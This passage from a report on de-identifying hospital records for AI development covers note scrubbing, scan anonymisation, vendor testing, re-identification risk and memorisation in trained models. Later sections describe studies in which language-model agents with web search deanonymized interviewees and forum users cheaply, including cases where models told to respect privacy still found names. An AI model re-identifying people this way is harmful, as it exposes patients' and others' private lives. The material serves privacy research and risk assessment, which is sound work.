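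The psychiatrists could diagnose the rewritten cases about as well as the originals, but these were polished textbook cases. The system also swaps test results for others with the same clinical meaning, so a developer who wants to predict kidney failure from small changes in a blood test could not use its output.

Another option is to leave the narrative in the notes unchanged and keep the notes on a secure system. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* reviews this approach in Britain.

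### What the model loses

In Ruth's sentence, the software's two mistakes removed the fact that her circulation got worse after she stopped a drug. Mistakes like this are common. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues, 2025) surveyed research on removing identifiers with language models and found that the studies' results were hard to compare because their data and measures differed so much. For the same paper, a computer scientist and a physician reviewed 500 wrong removals from each of several systems. In hospital discharge summaries, 252 to 444 of each 500 changed clinical information, compared with 14 to 89 in referral letters to rheumatologists. Physicians judged that 68% to 87% of these changes, depending on the system, could affect diagnosis or treatment. The systems had removed drug names and doses, and in one example the word "stop" from "stop smoking".

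These figures are shares of the errors, not of the notes. By the team's automatic measure, 90% to 95% of the text in the referral letters kept its clinical meaning. But the losses are concentrated in certain kinds of words. In the Greek test, the software altered 190 of 6,747 clinical terms, and 143 of these were drug names or conditions named after a person, like Raynaud's. It replaced them with fictional names, which left no sign of the change, whereas tags would at least have let a developer count the gaps.

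Correct removals can also discard useful clinical information. Suppose a patient with pneumonia has just come back from Phoenix. Doctors would consider valley fever, a fungal infection that people catch from the soil in Arizona. Safe Harbor allows the hospital to keep the state, so "Arizona" would preserve the clue, while [PLACE] would remove it. Substituting another city could be worse. If the software changed Phoenix to Cincinnati, the note would suggest histoplasmosis, a different fungal disease that is common in the Ohio valley.

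Ages need similar care. Hellemans and colleagues object to software that records a two-month-old's age as "0 years", because a paediatrician treats a newborn and an 11-month-old very differently. Their system rounds adults' ages to whole years and keeps finer units for small children.

De-identification methods with mathematical privacy guarantees lose more of the useful information in notes. Miranda, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private De-identification of Dutch Clinical Notes*, tested methods that randomly replace words with others close in meaning, with a setting that controls how much the text can reveal. On 102 intensive-care notes, the strictest settings left fewer than ten of the marked links between drugs and disorders, too few to train a model to recognise side effects. Using a language model to remove identifiers before the random replacement gave a better balance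 of privacy and usefulness.

### Scans

Hospitals store most scans in a format called DICOM, which keeps the picture and a header of labelled fields in one file. The header usually contains the patient's name, birth date and record number, the hospital, the time of the scan and the machine's serial number. Software can delete these fields, but manufacturers add fields of their own and staff type comments into others, so it is safer to list the fields to keep and delete everything else. The list should include the distance between pixels, because without it a model can't distinguish a 5-millimetre shadow on the lung from a 15-millimetre one.

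Some identifiers are printed on the image itself, such as the patient's name, which ultrasound machines often put in a corner. A buyer of old prenatal scans like those on sale in Shenzhen should look for this first. Software finds the text by character recognition, or from a list of where each type of machine prints it, and paints over it. Stanford's system combines a standard tool from the Radiological Society of North America with its own rules for the hospital's machines, and cleans images when a researcher asks for them. Software that relies on a list of positions can miss the name if a new machine prints it somewhere else, and painting over too large an area can hide part of the patient's anatomy.

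CT and MRI scans of the head record the skin as well as the brain, so ordinary software can rebuild the patient's face, which someone could then compare with photographs. Safe Harbor bars full-face photographs "and any comparable images", and a hospital would be wise to assume that this includes a rebuilt face. Software can cut the face out of the scan, blur it, or replace it with an average face.

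Any method of removing the face from a scan can affect later measurements. Programs that measure the brain often use the skull and skin to line up the scan with a standard map, and a careless cut can remove brain tissue behind the forehead. Suppose a patient's brain shrinks by 2% in a year, and removing the face lowers the measured volume by 0.5%. If the seller removed the face from only the second scan, the patient would appear to have lost about 2.5%, and the error would equal three months of shrinkage. A seller should process all of a patient's scans with the same version of the software, and measure a sample of scans before and after. For a model that studies the eyes, sinuses or jaw, removing the face destroys the data the model needs, and the developer will probably have to work on the original scans inside the hospital's system.

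### Accepting or rejecting a vendor's notes

A developer can't measure recall on its own, because it never sees the original notes. If the vendor replaced identifiers with made-up ones, the developer also can't tell which real ones remain. The hospital that wrote the notes has to run the test, or allow a reviewer to run it under a business associate agreement. The developer can make the following steps a condition of payment.

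1. **Agree what counts as an identifier.** Palacios and colleagues treat a hospital's abbreviation as protected, while Rorris and colleagues say that Safe Harbor doesn't require the removal of a hospital's name. The contract should settle this and include a list of local abbreviations, buildings and clinic codes.
2. **Draw a random sample from the hospital's own notes.** Take one note per patient, and make sure that every clinic and type of note is included. Add extra notes from patients whose names the software is most likely to miss.
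3. **Have two people mark the originals separately.** They should do this before they see what the software removed. A third person then settles disagreements and looks at the software's extra removals, some of which may be identifiers that both readers missed.
4. **Report each kind of miss separately.** A patient's full name is a different matter from half a letterhead.
5. **Count the damage.** List the drugs, doses, ages and diagnoses in the sample and check how many are still there and correct.
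6. **Search every note for what the hospital already knows.** The chart holds each patient's name, birth date and phone number, so a program can look for them in all that patient's cleaned notes. This won't find Ellen, but it covers the whole delivery. It should run before the hospital adds substitutes, or a common surname used as a substitute may raise false alarms.

Checking cleaned notes takes a larger sample than most people expect. If reviewers find no identifiers in a random sample of *n* notes, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3/*n* of all the notes contain any. In *Balancing Privacy Protection and Reproducible Entity Extraction in Real-World Data*, Japanese researchers checked 400 cleaned notes and found no names, addresses or other direct identifiers. They called this a sanity check, which is fair, because even a simple random sample of that size gives a limit of 0.75%,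 or 7,500 notes in a delivery of a million.

Lowering the limit to 0.1% requires 3,000 notes with no problems. Zambare and colleagues cite a study in which people took about 87 seconds to clean a note by hand. At that speed, two readers who each checked all 3,000 notes would need about 145 hours in total, a small cost compared with a licence worth millions of dollars.

The two sides should set limits on missed identifiers before anyone looks at the results. A developer might reject any delivery in which the sample contains a patient's full name, phone number or record number, but accept a few stray months and years if the expert determination allows for them. If the misses share a cause, such as a letterhead that the software doesn't recognise, the vendor can fix it and the hospital can test again. The second test needs a new sample because the software will do well on the notes used to correct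 it. The hospital should also repeat the test whenever the vendor adds a clinic or changes its software.

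## Estimating whether patients can be re-identified

Removing identifiers from Ruth's chart, notes and X-ray makes it less likely that someone will work out whose they are. Published estimates of the remaining risk range from 0.013% to 99.98%, mainly because researchers counted different things and made different assumptions about how much an attacker knows.

### Unique, matched and confirmed

A patient is unique in a dataset if nobody else in it shares her combination of quasi-identifiers. To name her, an attacker also needs an outside list, such as a voter roll, that includes her name and the same details. The share of patients an attacker can match is therefore usually smaller than the share who are unique. Typing errors or the right person's absence from the list will make some matches wrong, so the share of patients whose matches are confirmed as correct is smaller still.

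The Personal Genome Project, whose volunteers publish their DNA and health details online, allows a rough comparison of how many people have unique details, how many can be named, and how many are named correctly. *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (Schneier, 2013) describes how the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney's team reviewed 1,130 volunteers, of whom about 579 had given their ZIP code, birth date and sex. National estimates suggest that 63% to 87% of Americans have a unique combination of those details, so perhaps 365 to 504 of the 579 did. The team named 241 of them using voter rolls and other public records. The project confirmed that 97% of the names were right, allowing for nicknames. That is about 234 people, or 40% of those who gave all three details and 21% of everyone reviewed.

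The national estimates come from census counts. Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, calculated that 365 days, 100 birth years, two sexes and the five ZIP codes on the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, make 365,000 combinations. The city had 54,805 voters, so most would have a combination to themselves. Data Privacy Lab's *Identifiability Project* reports her national result: 216 million of 248 million people, or 87%, were probably unique on five-digit ZIP code, sex and birth date. The share was 53% with town in place of ZIP code, and 18% with county. Golle, in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, used the 2000 census instead of the 1990 one and got 63% rather than 87%. Sweeney did not identify the 216 million people by name, and these figures don't show how many of them an attacker could find on a list.

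The 99.98% estimate is also about uniqueness. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019) built a statistical model that learns from a sample how details such as birth date, location and marital status combine, then estimates the chance that someone who looks unique in the sample is unique in the whole population. They concluded that 15 demographic details would single out 99.98% of Americans. In the blog post *Anonymous Until It Isn't*, zachevans argues that the trade in de-identified health data assumes the opposite. But Safe Harbor removes the exact birth date and most of the location, and an attacker would still need a named list with the same 15 details. The model is more useful to a buyer for judging how far to trust a match when the dataset covers only part of the population.

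### What the attacker already knows

Statisticians usually consider three attackers, called the prosecutor, the journalist and the marketer. The prosecutor knows that the target is in the data. Ruth's neighbour is a prosecutor if he knows that her hospital sold its pneumonia records. In the k-anonymous table described earlier, he had a one in 15 chance of picking her record, and a far higher chance if he also knew about her scleroderma.

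The journalist doesn't know whether the target is in the data. Suppose he finds a record that might be Ruth's. If ages are spread evenly, as assumed earlier, her ZIP area has about 1,250 women in their seventies, and any of them could be the patient. His chance of being right is about one in 1,250, even if the file contains only one woman of that age.

The marketer wants to name as many patients as possible and doesn't mind some mistakes. If he has a list naming all 58 patients in the table and assigns the names at random within each of its four groups, on average he will get one right per group, or four of 58 (about 7%), but he won't know which ones are right.

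A risk estimate for one of these attackers can be badly wrong for another, so a buyer who reads that the risk is 0.01% should ask which attacker the expert assumed.

### The governor's record

In May 1996 William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts, collapsed at a graduation ceremony and spent a night in hospital. A state insurance agency had given researchers hospital data on state employees that left out names but included birth dates, sexes and five-digit ZIP codes. Sweeney, then a graduate student, bought the Cambridge voter list for $20. Six people on it shared Weld's birth date, three of them were men, and of those only Weld lived in his ZIP code. This let her identify his hospital record, which she sent to his office. The US health department cited her Cambridge work when it proposed the Privacy Rule in 1999, and Safe Harbor's limits on dates and ZIP codes are largely a response to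 it.

In *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*, Barth-Jones (2012) objected that the voter list could not have proved the match because it covered 55% of Cambridge's roughly 99,000 residents. A man who wasn't on the list might have shared Weld's date of birth and ZIP code. The 2000 census counted 174 men aged 50 in that ZIP code, so the chance that none of the other 173 had Weld's birthday is (364/365)¹⁷³, or 62%.

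This calculation probably exaggerates the doubt, because the voter list had already ruled out the other registered men. About 35% of the city's adults were not on the list. If the same was true of men aged 50, about 61 of them were not on it. The chance that none of those 61 shared Weld's birthday is (364/365)⁶¹, or 85%, so the list was good evidence but not proof.

Barth-Jones's other objection is stronger. Newspapers had reported the date of Weld's admission, his tests and his diagnosis of influenza, so anyone could have found his record without a voter list. Sweeney was therefore a prosecutor in the statisticians' sense, and most patients' illnesses are not reported in the news. Barth-Jones also reran the voter-list attack under Safe Harbor and found that Weld would have been hidden among 7,299 other men of his age in the three-digit ZIP area. Safe Harbor would have removed the admission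 date too, but it would have left the influenza diagnosis, the stress test and the one-night stay.

### Fourteen attacks, and one on Safe Harbor data

El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2011), in *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data*, looked for cases in which someone had re-identified people, and left out studies that only calculated a risk. They found 14 cases, six of which involved health data.

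| First reported | Attacker | People re-identified | De-identified to a HIPAA standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Researcher (the governor's record) | 1 of 135,000 | No |
| 2006 | Researchers | 79% of 550 | No |
| 2006 | Expert witness, using cancer registry data | 18 of 20 | No |
| 2007 | Canadian broadcaster | 1, total not given | No |
| 2009 | Canadian researcher | 1 of 3,510 | No |
| 2010 | Researchers working for the US government | 2 of 15,000 | Yes, Safe Harbor |

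The average success rate in the health attacks was 34%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 74%. This average isn't a patient's risk, though people sometimes cite it as one, because it gives a lot of weight to small files that nobody had properly de-identified. Adding up the five attacks with known totals gives about 456 of 154,080 records, or 0.3%. That isn't a patient's risk either, because Sweeney was looking for only one of the 135,000 people in her file.

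El Emam and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence to judge de-identification. Only two of the 14 attacks were on data that met a recognised standard, and one of those two concerned British census records. The published cases may also overstate or understate how often attacks succeed, because journals may not want failed attacks and someone with a bad motive would keep a successful one quiet. The review mentions an anecdote about one such attack, in which a banker used loan applications to find his borrowers in a cancer registry.

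The team had a financial interest in the question. El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2015) disclosed in *Correction* that they all did paid consulting on de-identification and that El Emam had founded a company, Privacy Analytics. This doesn't change the count, which anyone can check against the published attacks.

The US government's test is the one in the review that most resembles a hospital selling records. A team of statisticians took about 15,000 admission records of Hispanic patients from one hospital system, covering 2004 to 2009, removed the Safe Harbor identifiers, and tried to match the records to a commercial marketing file with 30,000 records. *Evaluating the re-identification risk of a clinical study report* lists 20 suspected matches. The hospital checked them and confirmed two, or 0.013% of the patients. An attacker without the hospital's help would have had no easy way to tell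 which two were correct.

The statisticians in this test acted as marketers working from a commercial list. The test did not cover relatives or colleagues who know when a particular patient was ill, or records that include notes. According to Barth-Jones, the risk is below 0.22% even under very cautious assumptions about what the attacker knows. That figure is an average, and the risk for a patient as unusual as Ruth could be far higher.

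### When the patient has been in the news

Sweeney later tested whether an attacker who knows something about a person's illness could find their record. Washington State sold records of hospital stays without patients' names, under its own rules rather than Safe Harbor. In *Only You, Your Doctor, and Many Others May Know*, she took newspaper stories that named hospital patients and looked for a record that fitted each one. She found a single matching record 43% of the time. Palacios and colleagues report this as 35 of 81 named patients, in data that included the hospital, diagnosis and attending doctor.

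Newspapers had reported the accidents or illnesses of all 81 people, so the 43% does not apply to everyone treated in Washington that year. It is a better guide to whether an employer or neighbour could re-identify a patient, because they often know the same facts as a reporter, such as the hospital, the rough date and what was wrong. Washington later tightened its rules, partly by limiting the fields that Sweeney had used.

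*Risks to Patient Privacy* repeated the exercise with hospital data from Maine and Vermont, and with versions of the same data cut down to the Safe Harbor standard. Under the states' own rules, 28% of the people named in Maine news stories and 34% of those in Vermont matched a single record. Safe Harbor reduced these shares to about 3% and 11%, but for people whose illness someone knew about, the risk was still hundreds of times higher than the 0.013% in the government test.

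Australia's health department made a similar mistake in 2016, when it published billing records for a tenth of the population, about 2.9 million people, some going back to 1984. It had encrypted the patients' numbers and shifted the dates slightly. A team at the University of Melbourne compared the records with public facts about well-known people, such as the dates of operations and births. *Health Data in an Open World* (2017) describes such facts as a "digital fingerprint" that should look the same in every dataset where the person appears. The team found exactly one matching record for each of seven prominent Australians, including members of parliament and a footballer.

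The seven matches were unconfirmed. Nine in ten Australians were not in the file, so a record that fits a politician could belong to someone else who had similar operations at about the same time. But a match becomes more convincing with each further fact that fits, and 30 years of bills contain many facts. The yearly updates that a drug developer pays for also add facts that can strengthen a match.

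### Faces and chest X-rays

Scans can identify a patient even with no text attached. Schwarz and colleagues (2019), at the Mayo Clinic, photographed 84 volunteers who had had an MRI scan of the head, rebuilt a face from each scan and gave both sets of images to commercial face-recognition software. The software picked the right scan for 70 of the 84 volunteers, or 83%. In a 2021 study by the same team, it did so for 97% of 157 volunteers. After common programs had removed the faces from the scans, the software still matched 28% to 38% of them.

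The software had to choose among at most 157 people, all of whom were known to be in the set. Searching millions of photographs from social media would produce many more false matches. Still, a hospital shouldn't assume that removing the faces from its scans has eliminated this risk.

Packhäuser and colleagues (2022) trained a model on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from about 30,800 patients to predict whether two images showed the same person. It was right for about 96% of the test pairs. The model doesn't identify patients by name, but someone who already had one X-ray labelled with a patient's name, perhaps from a stolen file, could use such a model to look for that patient's other images in a de-identified dataset and read the findings attached to them.

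### Language models as attackers

Until recently, a person had to read free text to re-identify a patient from it. A language model can now read a note, list its clues, search the web and propose a name. Researchers have tested parts of this process on medical records, but have tested the whole process mostly on other kinds of text.

In *DIRI*, Morris, Campion and colleagues (2024) trained a model to match real clinical notes on heart-failure patients in New York to a database of patient profiles containing birth dates, addresses and similar details. The model matched about 90% of the notes with identifiers left in. It still matched 9%, out of several thousand patients, after the best of three de-identification tools had masked every identifier it recognised. The researchers chose notes with many identifying details because the model matched only 5% when they used each patient's first note.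 The model also had a complete set of profiles to choose from, which an outside attacker would have to steal.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) criticise Safe Harbor in *Paradox of De-identification*. They used standard software to remove the identifiers from 222,949 notes from NYU Langone, a New York hospital system. They then trained BERT, a fairly small language model, to predict six facts from the remaining text: the patient's sex, borough, type of insurance and neighbourhood income, and the year and month of the note. It predicted sex correctly over 99.7% of the time and did better than chance on all six. An attacker could then select everyone in the patient database who fits the predictions and pick one at random. At best, this gave a 0.34% chance of naming the right patient, against 0.0091% for an attacker who always guessed the most common values.

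*Paradox of De-identification* mainly argues that the medical content itself reveals who patients are. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, a model scored 59 at predicting a patient's borough from the diagnosis alone, 78 from the de-identified note and 83 from the original note. Removing the identifiers therefore removed little of the information about where patients lived. However, knowing only the borough is far from enough to identify someone, since even the smallest in New York has about half a million residents.

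Jiang and colleagues also apply the 0.34% to the 278 million Americans who live in cities, and wrongly conclude that accepting such a risk would expose over 800,000 people. The attacker's chance of picking the right patient depends on how many patients fit the attacker's guesses. With ten times as many patients in the database, about ten times as many would fit, and the chance would be a tenth as large. The expected number of correct matches would therefore stay at about 58 (0.34% of the roughly 17,000 patients in the test) however large the database became. The attacker also couldn't tell which matches were correct. The result is good evidence that de-identified notes still contain clues to patients' identities, but it's a poor guide to how many people an attacker could name.

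Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation*, measured how many masked details a model could restore. They used 127 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights in which people had masked names, dates, places and other details. The model searched a collection of documents for relevant passages, guessed one masked detail at a time, and put each guess into the text before moving to the next. Repeating this in several orders and combining the results by vote improved the accuracy, as did using a model trained to reason step by step. With the kind of background material available on the web, the best version restored 15% of the masked details exactly. With the original judgments in its collection, it restored 57%.

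These figures are shares of details, and the study did not count how many people the model identified. The 57% applies to an attacker who already has the original records and would have little need of the de-identified copy.

In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, with identifying details removed. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used ordinary language models with web search to link six of 24 scientists' interviews to particular published work, which in some cases identified the scientist. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) named nine of 33 scientists from the same collection and got two wrong, although they could not fully verify the matches.

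Lermen and colleagues also took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, removed the links and other direct identifiers, and asked an AI agent to identify them. It named 226 correctly, or 67%, and 25 wrongly. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The team notes that people who had linked to their own profiles were probably easier to find than those who wanted to stay anonymous.

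Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, provide the best check on how far such results apply to ordinary people. They generated 822 artificial interviews from public information about real people, so they knew whom each interview described. The best models identified 47% to 48% of the people. Without web search, three models still identified 15% to 28% from what they had learned in training. But all 822 people had identified themselves on a Reddit forum and linked to web pages about themselves. A similar search on all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews found 43 matches (3.4%) that held up to repeated checking.

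Wen and Li also found that models' confidence ratings often separate right answers from wrong ones. For the six strongest setups, keeping only the answers that the model marked as high-confidence raised the share of correct names from between 18% and 45% to between 89% and 97%. This makes the US government's earlier test less reassuring. The attacker in that test had 18 wrong names among 20 and would have needed to phone people to find the right ones, but an agent that can sort good matches from bad does much of that work for a few dollars.

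Masking more names would not have solved the problem either. Wen and Li masked all the named people, places and organisations in a sample of interviews that models had identified, and at least one model still succeeded on 85% of them. Telling the models to respect privacy cut the success rate from 75% to 22%, but in 37% of the answers that withheld the name, the model had already found it during its search.

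Most patients have less public information about them than a scientist or someone who hosts a question session on Reddit. Ruth's hospital stay is probably not on the web. If she had joined a public scleroderma group, or her family had raised money online for her care, it would be, and an agent could then search for many of the details in her doctor's note.

### Outside data after the sale

Outside data keep accumulating while the buyer holds the records, and phone location data are a growing source of matches. *Your Phone Knows You're at the Doctor, and Data Brokers Do, Too* (Scaturro and Zenda, 2026) reports that HIPAA doesn't cover the location a phone sends out while its owner is in a hospital. The Federal Trade Commission has told one company to stop selling data on visits to hospitals, dialysis clinics and abortion clinics, collected from hundreds of millions of devices. Little prevents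 other companies from selling such data, although some states are passing their own rules.

Location data from Ruth's phone would show it at the hospital for four nights from 9 February. Suppose that 2,000 patients a year stay there for exactly four nights. If the dataset keeps the real dates, as a limited data set may, only five or six of those patients would have arrived on the same day as Ruth, and her age and sex would probably single her out. If it keeps only the year and the length of stay, as under Safe Harbor, someone with the phone data would still have 2,000 records to consider, or 20 if one in 100 was a woman of 71. Removing dates therefore matters more now that location data is on sale.

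Breaches give attackers more data to match against de-identified records. *Proposal of a procedure to stratify the reidentification risk of medical data* (Behre, Kesztyüs and colleagues, 2026) cites 725 reported breaches of American health data in 2023, involving more than 133 million records. If thieves stole the claims file from Ruth's insurer, they would have her name next to the dates and codes of her stay. They could use those dates and codes to find her de-identified chart and read the doctor's note, which the insurer never had.

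Social media posts also accumulate, and a relative's post about an illness may stay online for decades. Time can also lower the risk. People move house, change their names and die, and El Emam and colleagues warn that a match between files from different years may look right but be wrong. But facts that don't change, such as a birth year, a rare disease or the shape of a face, become more useful to an attacker every year because more lists contain them.

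### Whether de-identification "works"

Researchers have argued for more than a decade about whether de-identification works, partly because they mean different things by "works". In 2014 the privacy specialists Ann Cavoukian and Daniel Castro published a defence of it, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Edward Felten replied in *No silver bullet* that it doesn't work. Narayanan and Felten explain in a footnote that they mean it can't resist someone who is trying to defeat it. Deven McGraw, then a senior privacy official at the US health department, told Health Data Management, in *Data Re-Identification Remains Risk Despite HIPAA Safeguards*, that this kind of criticism misunderstands the aim, because the HIPAA standard was never meant to reduce the risk of re-identification to zero.

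Both positions can be true of the same file, because a determined neighbour could very likely find Ruth in a Safe Harbor dataset even though the average patient in it faces a re-identification risk well below 1%.

There is strong evidence that, once the Safe Harbor identifiers are removed from a table, a stranger with a commercial list can name very few patients and will get most of the names wrong. That evidence comes mainly from one test on one group of patients in one hospital system, before language models could search the web, and it doesn't cover notes or attackers who know the patient. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* adds that researchers have described no further method of attack for data in a secure system that keeps outsiders out and stops users from bringing in other datasets. This is encouraging, but part of the reason is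 that few people have been in a position to try.

Most of the attacks cited as evidence that de-identification is broken targeted data that nobody had de-identified to a standard, people who were already in the public eye, or text that wasn't medical, so their highest success rates shouldn't be applied to patients. But they show that exact dates, places and life stories can identify people, and that the cost of finding them has fallen to a few dollars. For clinical notes, a seller should no longer rely on the 0.013% figure. No study described here gave a current AI agent real de-identified notes and web access, then checked its answers against the hospital's records. Ethics approval for such a test is hard to get because the agent would be sending details of real patients to a search engine.

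Jiang and colleagues, among the strongest critics of Safe Harbor, recommend controlling access to riskier data more strictly and telling patients that de-identification lowers the risk of re-identification but doesn't remove it. A defender of Safe Harbor could accept both recommendations.

### A worked estimate

El Emam and colleagues treat the overall chance of re-identification as the chance that someone tries, multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds. Suppose Ruth's hospital licenses the charts and notes of 50,000 pneumonia patients to a developer for five years. The figures below for the chance of an attempt are illustrative guesses.

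An employee of the developer might know one of the patients and try to find their record. If the chance of such an attempt is one in 10,000 for any given patient, a patient in a group of 15 has an overall chance of being re-identified of 1/10,000 × 1/15, or one in 150,000. Ruth's disease would probably single her out, so an attempt to find her would have about a 90% chance of success, and her overall chance is about one in 11,000. If the hospital had put the file on the open web, many more people who know Ruth could look for her. If that raised the chance of an attempt to one in 100, her overall chance would be about one in 110.

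Next, suppose there is a 1% chance over the five years that someone tries to name as many patients as possible. The result depends almost entirely on which study we use to estimate the chance of success.

| Source of the success rate | Share named | Patients named if someone tries | Multiplied by the 1% chance of an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government test: Safe Harbor tables and a marketing list | 0.013% | about 7 | 0.07 |
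| Wen and Li: real interviews and AI agents with web search | 3.4% | 1,700 | 17 |

The true figure for clinical notes could be between these or outside them. Patients usually have less about them online than the professionals in the interviews, but their notes contain more personal detail. An average of 17 patients is also misleading by itself, because it means a 99% chance that nobody is named and a 1% chance that 1,700 people are. The hospital has to decide whether it could accept 1,700 people being named.

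The hospital can measure the success rate of re-identification on its own notes instead of borrowing a rate from elsewhere. *Re-identification Risks in HIPAA Safe Harbor Data* (Sweeney, Yoo and colleagues, 2017) tested data from a study of household pollution. The people attacking the data didn't know the participants' names, and the people scoring the answers didn't know the attackers' method. A hospital could keep the two roles separate in the same way when testing a sample of its notes, with the agent working inside the hospital's system on a copy of the public sources.

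*Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) proposes a more automatic version. A language model acts as the attacker and produces a shortlist of possible matches for each note, long enough to include the right patient with a chosen level of confidence. The hospital then holds back or further edits any note whose shortlist is too short. Under the European Medicines Agency's threshold, which Ontario's privacy regulator also uses, a shortlist would need about 11 names.

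Nobody has a comparable way to measure the chance of an attempt, because people who fail, or who succeed and keep quiet, don't report their attempts. Behre and colleagues suggest scoring the attacker's motivation, skills and resources from 1 to 3, along with the state of the data and the security around it. These scores are judgements too, but the expert has to write down the reasons for them. Cost is one of the few parts that can be calculated. At $1 to $4 a profile, running an agent on all 50,000 patients would cost $50,000 to $200,000, which would put off a curious employee. Running it on only the 100 patients with the most unusual stories would cost at most $400.

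The chance that someone tries to re-identify patients and the chance that they succeed tend to rise together. El Emam and colleagues note that a low chance of success discourages people from trying, so better tools would raise both. If they doubled the chance of success and tripled the chance of an attempt, the overall risk would be six times as high. An expert should therefore show the overall risk for several chances of an attempt, from 0.1% to 100%. The 100% figure is right for a file that anyone can download or one stolen by thieves who want the names.

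## Testing whether a trained model reveals its patients

Developers who keep every record on a locked server usually still let other people use the trained model, which can reveal information about the patients. Most of what a model learns is general, such as what pneumonia looks like on an X-ray. But no general pattern fits a very unusual record, so training may reduce the model's error on that record only by fitting the parameters to it, which researchers call memorisation.

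An attacker might get a trained model to reproduce a training record. For example, a note-writing model given the first words of a patient's admission note might write out the rest. In membership inference, the attacker works out whether a patient's record was in the training data at all, which is possible because models tend to be slightly more confident about records they have trained on. In attribute inference, someone who knows part of a patient's history uses the model to fill in a missing fact, such as a past abortion.

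Learning that someone's records were in a model's training data reveals a great deal if the developer used only people with one disease, but little if the data covers everyone who had a chest X-ray at a large hospital. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that uses routine blood tests to predict whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. Everyone in its training data has cancer, so an employer who had an applicant's blood results and could show that the applicant was in the data would learn the diagnosis.

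Simple models can leak membership too. *Private and interpretable clinical prediction with quantum-inspired tensor train models* (2026) describes how an attack on LORIS, a logistic regression model, identifies which public patient collections its developers used. A collection may be a small study or cover a single rare cancer.

### Language models trained on notes

The first tests on hospital notes were fairly reassuring. For *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?* (2021), researchers trained BERT on intensive-care notes with invented names put back in, then tried to make it link names to illnesses, but their simple probes recovered nothing useful. In *Membership Inference Attack Susceptibility of Clinical Language Models*, Jagannatha, Rawat and Yu (2021) tried to tell snippets of training notes from other snippets. Their best attack, which needed access to the model's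 internals, labelled training snippets as training data about 7 percentage points more often than other snippets. For the smallest model, the gap was about 2 points. Patients with rarer combinations of diseases seemed more exposed.

These models were small by current standards, and larger ones repeat much more. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, trained models to make diagnoses from 10,000 inpatient records at Yale's hospitals. The models reproduced 3,192 pieces of protected health information. The team also read 200 outputs and found 98 cases of sensitive details outside the legal definition, such as family relationships.

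In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) tested how much an attacker would need to know to make a model reveal information about its patients. They trained a nine-billion-parameter language model on 378,035 notes from family practices, with names left in. Then they asked it to write notes about particular patients, giving it more information each time.

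When the prompt contained only facts such as age, sex and occupation, the model copied very little and recovered sensitive diagnoses about as often as guessing would. Other prompts contained what an appointment reminder might show, such as the patient's name and date of birth, the date of the last visit, the doctor and the practice. With these prompts, the model copied at least one passage of 30 or more consecutive tokens (words or parts of words) from that patient's notes in 95.9% of cases. Its outputs also separated patients who had had an abortion from those who had not with an AUC of 0.91, and patients with HIV from those without it with an AUC of 0.82. The AUC is the chance that a test scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

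These figures are closer to a worst case than a typical one, because the team left identifiers in the notes, used only patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis, and tested the model before the further training that usually turns it into a product. About 36% of the copied text was standard wording, such as "negative for chest pain", which reveals nothing about anyone. Still, a clinic that trained a model on its own identifiable notes would be in a similar position, and many people see appointment reminders.

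### Leak or good guess

A model that names a patient's illness may be using general medical knowledge rather than recalling that patient's record. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in a model that continues a patient's sequence of diagnosis codes, medicines and tests. Given a very low count of one kind of immune cell, the model often predicted HIV, as a doctor might. It also predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its continuations for a 48-year-old whose record showed little more than some falls and a short emergency visit. That prediction is harder to explain from the prompt.

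One proposed test is to change a personal detail, such as the patient's age, and run the model again. If the model still makes the sensitive prediction after small changes in age, it is probably using a general pattern. If the prediction disappears, the model may have memorized that patient's record. This is a useful first check, but it can mislead because many illnesses depend on age.

Comparing patients in the training data with similar patients outside it is more reliable. Ronaghi's team matched patients by age, sex and number of notes. When the prompt included appointment details, the AUC was higher for the training patients, by 0.32 for HIV and 0.29 for abortion. When it included only public facts, there was no difference on average. The first result is good evidence of leakage, and the second shows that someone who knows only public facts could learn little from the model beyond what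 it would infer about similar patients.

Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, made the same comparison for a model of coded records from 228,508 patients in Boston. They gave the model just enough of each patient's history to single that patient out, then looked for a depression diagnosis in what it wrote next. Among patients with the diagnosis, depression appeared in 16.4% of continuations for those in the training data and 16.8% for those outside it. For patients without the diagnosis, it appeared in 11% to 12% of continuations.

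The team then ran a stricter test. They added a random label, A or B, called a canary, to the end of each patient's record and trained a second copy of the model. The label has nothing to do with the patient's health, so the model can recall it better than chance only by memorising it. The AUC was 0.549 for training patients and 0.500 for the rest, which is weak but real memorisation. To check that the test could detect heavy memorisation, they overtrained another copy on only 1,000 patients, and it recalled almost every label.

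Stibbe's results probably differ from Ronaghi's because of the data as well as the model. Stibbe's model had about 50 million parameters and was trained on codes without names or dates. Ronaghi's was far larger, and its training notes repeated some private passages many times because doctors often paste old text into new notes.

### What an average hides

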